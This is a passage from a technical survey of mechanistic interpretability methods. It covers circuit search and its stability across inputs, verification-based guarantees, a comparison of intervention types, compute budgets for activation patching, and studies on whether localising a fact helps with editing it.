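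One study compared the two kinds of evaluation on the edges that appeared under all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level evaluation and 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level evaluation. The gap was largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at 0.85. Anyone who used source-level evaluation on that model would have concluded that the shared edges were almost enough, when most of the performance came from unselected edges.

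Accuracy also depended on the replacement value. The full circuits worked well in the four larger models when edges outside the circuit took their values from the corrupted input, the same replacement ACDC had used to select the circuits. When those edges took mean values instead, accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the five models. When they were set to zero, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. These circuits are sufficient only if the rest of the model behaves roughly as it would on a similar prompt.

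The best search method also depends on the task. When EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as ACDC's, they recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. The two methods had performed similarly on the models with known circuits.

### When different inputs give different circuits

A circuit that changes with the input might mean that the model uses several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the copying task fixed and changing only how common the words were. The circuits did differ. They compared them by overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

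| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches of the same band, although circuits from different searches performed equally well on each other's test data.

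Edges found in only one band didn't appear to help that band much more than the others. In the largest model, adding them to the shared edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between where edges are found and where they help "phantom specialization". In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict shared set and the full circuits. Small differences in the data probably determine which of several possible routes ACDC keeps.

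The researchers trained small transformers to check that their tests could detect real specialisation. The first token of the prompt determined which of two rules the model followed, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorised table. Direct ablation confirmed that six models used separate components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. In a replication with subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed in structure but worked across frequency bands, although one of the five models showed a small but significant advantage for a circuit's own band.

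The practical advice is to repeat the search on fresh samples, keep the edges that most runs select, and test each circuit on every condition. Low overlap with someone else's circuit is only weak evidence against either circuit. Transfer also needs testing in both directions. In the largest model, circuits found using the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common ones, but circuits found using the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The circuits for the rarer words were larger, which probably explains most of the difference, since agreement circuits didn't show the same pattern in size or transfer.

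### What an average over prompts can hide

Changing word frequency alters a prompt only mildly, and changing the sentence template may matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that followed the prompt template. The same name-copying head could receive different signals in different families while doing the same job. But Franco and colleagues didn't test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts, so some of the differences could be phantom specialisation too.

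An average score doesn't reveal such families. The circuit in the first example averaged 3.2, but it could have scored 3.2 on every prompt, or 6.0 on half of them and 0.4 on the rest. Its faithfulness would be 0.875 either way, although in the second case the circuit contributes nothing on half of the prompts. Reporting the spread of scores, or the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, would distinguish the two cases.

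Averaging over prompts during the search causes two other problems. If a head has an effect of 1.0 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude it. If two equally common kinds of prompt rely on entirely different heads, both sets of heads may pass the cut-off. The resulting circuit has good recall for the task as a whole, but each prompt relies on only half of its heads. Grouping the prompts by template before searching helps with both problems, provided the researcher can guess which differences matter.

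In the copying study, averages don't seem to have hidden much disagreement between circuits. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an individual example was right in 78% to 93% of cases, and pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band.

### Guarantees over whole ranges

All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verification, which tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a continuous range. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ for the difference between the circuit's output and the model's:

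- **Input robustness:** the difference is at most δ for every input within a distance ε of a set of reference inputs, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values.
- **Patching robustness:** the difference is at most δ on each reference input, for every combination of outside activations that the model can produce on inputs in a chosen range.

Patching robustness addresses the problem Miller and colleagues raised, at least within the chosen range, because no replacement values from that range can invalidate the result. It doesn't cover replacing activations with zeros or means unless the model could produce those values there.

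To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and give both the same input. A verifier then looks for any input in the range that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To prove patching robustness, they give the full model a separate input from the range and copy its activations outside the circuit into the circuit's run. Exact proofs are possible for some networks, but verifiers usually save time by calculating bounds on the outputs. Loose bounds can cause a verifier to reject a robust circuit, so the search may keep components it could have removed.

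Tan and colleagues ran their searches on standard vision models from verification research and report that the resulting circuits were much more robust than those from sampling-based methods. Circuits from sampling-based methods could stop matching the model after extremely small changes to the input or the replacement values. Tan and colleagues note that this kind of work is still limited to small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. The guarantees also suit images better than text. An image with slightly altered pixels is still an image, but a small range around the embeddings of "Mary and John went to the store" contains no other sentences, not even the same one with different names.

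## Matching the intervention to the question

Finding out which heads affect an answer requires different evidence from showing that the model computes a carry, or that no other head contributes. It therefore helps to write down the intended claim before choosing a method.

### What to settle first

The model has to be able to do the task. *MIB* reports that GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of multiple-choice questions about colours. A study of how the model answers those colour questions would mostly explain wrong answers.

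The choice of intervention also depends on whether the researcher already has a hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to generate ideas, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to test whether a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. A circuit suggested by exploratory patching still needs a confirmatory test.

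The available data also limit the choice. In an appendix on types of intervention, Mueller and colleagues rate patching between minimal pairs as high in precision but low in recall, and replacement with a constant, such as zero or the mean, as high in recall but low in precision. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "the dog", but this is little evidence of how the model handles agreement in general. A single edit learned for a whole class of inputs, such as toxic text, falls in between.

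This ordering is a useful default, but the earlier experiments don't always follow it. Mean ablation identified nothing outside the known circuits, and Gaussian noise identified only heads from the reference list for IOI, even though Mueller and colleagues expect it to behave much like a constant.

Whether missed components or false positives are the more serious error depends on how the results will be used. Recall matters most for disabling a behaviour by removing components, because a missed backup could restore it. If someone plans to change the weights of every component on a list, precision matters more, since each false positive could lead them to damage something unrelated. Compute matters most when these priorities call for testing combinations of components, or when the model is too large to patch every component.

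### Advice for three goals

Mueller and colleagues organise their advice by the goal of the study. They want every explanation to be sparse, general, selective and faithful, and they add further requirements that depend on the goal.

To explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, they suggest starting with directions learned without labels, such as dictionary features, because people have to understand the result and these features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. To verify a hypothesis, they suggest searching for subspaces with a method like DAS and checking that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The subspace's readability matters less here because the hypothesis already specifies what it should mean. To localise a behaviour or edit the model, they consider a search over layers, heads or neurons sufficient, and they would judge an edit mainly by the edited model's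 performance.

Their appendix of research scenarios applies this advice to a model that answers multiple-choice questions:

- A team wants to predict when the model will fail, so that it knows whether to deploy it. It has no hypothesis, so it should search over dictionary features, which may reveal mechanisms nobody expected.
- Another team wants to correct particular wrong answers. It should search over whole layers or blocks and then use an editing method such as ROME, or MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once.
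- A third wants to know whether the model represents truthfulness as an independent concept. With labelled examples, it can train probes at each layer. If it can construct pairs that differ only in truthfulness, it should use the more precise counterfactual search over subspaces.

Heads and single neurons aren't the starting point in any of these scenarios. Mueller and colleagues reserve them mainly for small artificial tasks, where these components may have clear meanings, and for cases where training a good autoencoder isn't practical. An autoencoder can take more than a day to train on one A100 GPU, even for a model with under a billion parameters.

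Benchmarks support the advice on verifying hypotheses. DAS did best on *RAVEL* and in the causal-variable track of *MIB*, although its effects still need comparing with those of whole-state patching. For localisation, attribution and learned masks produced the best circuits in *MIB*, so an exhaustive search is often unnecessary.

The advice on explaining behaviour is less certain. Dictionary features did no better than neurons in *MIB*, although that test didn't involve discovering new concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the advice more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the numbers an MLP block writes to the residual stream as its neurons. Using the neurons inside the block instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller.

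Those circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features when the researchers scored components with integrated gradients. Scoring them with RelP removed this difference. RelP treats the model's curved functions as straight lines for each input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The findings also held when the researchers scored neurons without matched prompts, though they still had to specify a contrasting verb.

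This makes MLP neurons a sensible first choice when a model has no good dictionary, since they require no training and leave no reconstruction error. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The researchers found small groups of neurons with clear roles in a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and steering those groups changed the answer. This result is encouraging but comes from only one task.

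### The families compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections, not measurements on a common scale. For methods that target a concept, precision means leaving other concepts unchanged, and recall means changing or capturing all of the target concept.

| Intervention | Precision | Recall | Interpretability | Data needs | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
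| Whole-state patching | Low | High | Low | Input pairs | One run per site and pair | Changes every concept at the site |
| Zero or mean ablation | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low | None, or unlabelled inputs | One run per component and input | Does damage through an unusual value |
| Patching with minimal pairs | High | Low to medium | Medium | Matched pairs | One run per component and pair | Misses parts that handle what the inputs share |
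| Path patching | High | Low unless it covers every edge | High | Matched pairs | Two runs per edge and pair | Misses routes nobody tested |
| Attribution patching | Medium | Medium to high with a low cut-off | Same as the units scored | Usually input pairs | Three passes per pair | Misjudges curved responses |
| Circuit search | Medium | Medium | Medium | Input pairs | A few passes per pair, thousands of runs, or training | Drops one of two parts with the same job |
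| DAS | Medium, higher with the multi-task version | High for a well-defined variable | High if the hypothesis is right | Pairs with counterfactual answers | One training run per site | Creates an effect the model doesn't normally have |
| Dictionary features | Medium | Low to medium | High | Many unlabelled inputs | Training a dictionary, then a scan | Omits what the dictionary can't rebuild |
| Removing or rewriting a concept | Medium, lower for strong edits | Low for removal, high for rewriting | Medium | Labelled inputs | Training a probe | Changes related concepts too |
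| Steering | Low | Varies with strength | Medium | Labels or a chosen feature | One edited run per input | Works at layers that don't normally control the behaviour |
| Joint or conditional ablation | Medium | High for the sets tested | Low to medium | As for ablation, plus a known set for the conditional version | Grows with the number of sets | Adds general-purpose bystanders |

### Recommendations for common questions

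A good way to find which heads matter on a set of prompts is to patch every head in both directions, using at least two kinds of source prompt, and measure the logit difference. For larger models, Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, moving to smaller units where patching has an effect, and leaving path patching until last. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can then show whether one head acts through another, or acts directly while the other only strengthens or weakens its signal.

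The best data for testing whether a model uses a concept are pairs with counterfactual answers. If researchers can write such pairs, DAS is a good choice, preferably the multi-task version, with whole-state patching as a comparison. If they only have labels, it's better to rewrite the concept than to remove it, and to check what else the edit changed. A probe or a successful steering vector isn't enough by itself to show that the model uses the concept.

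Researchers can test whether a component is necessary by replacing its activation in a clean run, trying more than one replacement value. A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because backup components may be compensating. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually compensate only partly, by about 70% in one study, so replacing a main component usually still has a visible effect. But GPT-2 small almost fully made up for the loss of its name movers. A small effect therefore justifies calling a component unnecessary only after a search for backups.

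No set of experiments can prove that a researcher has found every contributor. The strongest practical case combines three results: patching everything outside the circuit has little effect on varied new prompts, searching again after removing the circuit finds nothing substantial, and random groups of rejected components have little joint effect. Even then, researchers should state which prompts they used and how small an effect their tests could have detected.

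Researchers can decide where to edit a model by trying the edit in several places and comparing the results on new prompts. Localisation can suggest candidates, but the evidence below doesn't support using it to make the final choice.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an established pipeline that uses causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, then methods such as ROME and MEMIT to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it.

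They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure a tracing effect around a given layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and scored the edit:

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If the false answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.98, for example, the score is 0.97/0.99, or 0.98.

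Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. ROME's rewrite score still averaged 99% at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the edit worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

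ROME alone may not be a fair test of causal tracing, because nearly every edit succeeds and little variation is left to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit itself resembled causal tracing, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway.

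Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, while editing requires knowing where a change in the weights will change the answer. Because information builds up over many layers, an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. They still see value in tracing, which drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their tests covered short English facts in models with up to 6 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the findings extend to other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

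Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the researcher found the right place in the model. They started from earlier work that used probes to choose 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original steering vectors, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, which looked like strong evidence that they were special.

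Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the larger sets, and none of the five had scored highly with a probe.

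A poor editing method can therefore make one location look special when a better method would succeed in many places. The study doesn't directly test causal localisation, because the heads were chosen using probes. But it fits the finding of Hase and colleagues, and *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) treats the two papers together as a sign that edits at many different locations can change a model's stored knowledge.

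Localisation may still help if researchers look for an intermediate step instead of an effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared components selected by causal tracing or attribution patching with MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the athlete's representation. For sports, they identified the lookup layers by finding where a probe's accuracy rose quickly. For other facts, they used path patching to find the components that extract the answer, and then the MLP layers that supply those components.

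Selecting components by their effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model. After edits to the lookup layers, the original answer was less likely to return when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question, or when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. They trained the same number of parameters for each way of selecting components, so the advantage didn't come from making a larger edit. They argue that output-based methods tend to select the parts that extract a fact, so the model can still reach the fact by another route.

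These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because edits at almost any layer can succeed on their own prompts and still differ in how well they survive new question formats and retraining. The lookup stage is a good candidate for a durable edit, at least for facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research studies facts because they have a clear subject, relation and answer. It's unclear whether the same layers would suit editing a skill or a habit.

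### A budget for 100 input pairs

Suppose a researcher has 100 matched pairs for IOI and wants to study GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Patching each head once per pair takes 14,400 altered forward passes. An attribution scan takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, and the researcher can then patch the 30 highest-ranked heads exactly.

| Stage | Passes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patch all 144 heads exactly | 14,400 forward | The individual effect of every head on these pairs |
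| Scan all heads with attribution patching | 200 forward, 100 backward | Which heads are worth testing |
| Patch the top 30 heads exactly | 3,000 forward | The individual effects of those 30 heads |
| Patch all 435 pairs of those 30 heads | 43,500 forward | Which pairs have more or less effect together than separately |
| Patch everything outside the proposed circuit, on 100 new pairs | 300 forward | Whether the circuit is sufficient on those pairs |

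The full exact sweep also needs 200 ordinary runs to save the source activations and measure the base outputs. The scan includes these runs, and the later stages reuse their results. Scanning and confirming therefore takes 3,200 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 14,600 forward passes for the full sweep. In a model this small, the full sweep is usually worth running because the scan can miss a head if its estimate is bad.

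All these figures are for patching in one direction. Confirming the 30 heads under both noising and denoising would take 6,000 altered passes and show whether each head is necessary, sufficient or both under the conditions tested.

Testing pairs takes about three times as many passes as the full sweep, but it can't find a backup outside the top 30 heads from the scan. If the researcher already knows the three name movers, conditional ablation is a better use of compute because it tests all the other heads in 28,400 runs for 100 prompts.

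The last stage takes fewer forward passes than the other exact tests because it patches many heads at once. It requires 200 ordinary runs for the new pairs and 100 altered runs. It is the only stage that tests the circuit as a whole, so there is little reason to skip it. If the circuit fails this test, either it is missing something or the replacement values are causing damage, and the researcher has to return to the earlier stages to find out which.

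### Are the causal variables subjective?

All of these methods depend on a sensible choice of variables. Causal analysis can estimate the effect of changing "truthfulness", but it can't determine what should count as truthfulness, or which edit to a sentence changes only that. Similarly, in epidemiology, "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period. Critics argue that interpretability researchers often switch to a finer intervention without noticing that people still have to judge whether it means what they think it means.

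Learning the variables without labels doesn't avoid this, because someone still chooses the training data, the form of the dictionary and the penalty for using many features. Similarly, *MIB* acknowledges that when its tests replace a name in the source prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from producing the right name. The choice of output measure also helps define the task.

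The best answer is that people choose the variables, but the results aren't arbitrary, because the model may not behave as researchers predict when they change a variable. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that it tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. Later work found that it tracked "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", switching the two on every turn. People came up with both descriptions, but the second matched the model's internal states better.

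This answer works only if others can check the choice of intervention. Researchers should define each variable in ordinary language, have people read a sample of the altered inputs to confirm that nothing unintended changed, and publish the labelling procedure as well as the code. Fixed sets of input pairs, like those in *MIB*, also let others repeat a test without unknowingly changing the question.

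The objection is weaker for a claim about a particular head, since the head is part of the network whatever we call it, though its measured effect still depends on the prompts, the replacement value and the output measure. The objection matters most for broad concepts such as truthfulness, where two reasonable definitions could select different subspaces and each pass its own tests. A failed test is evidence against only the definition tested, at the site tested.
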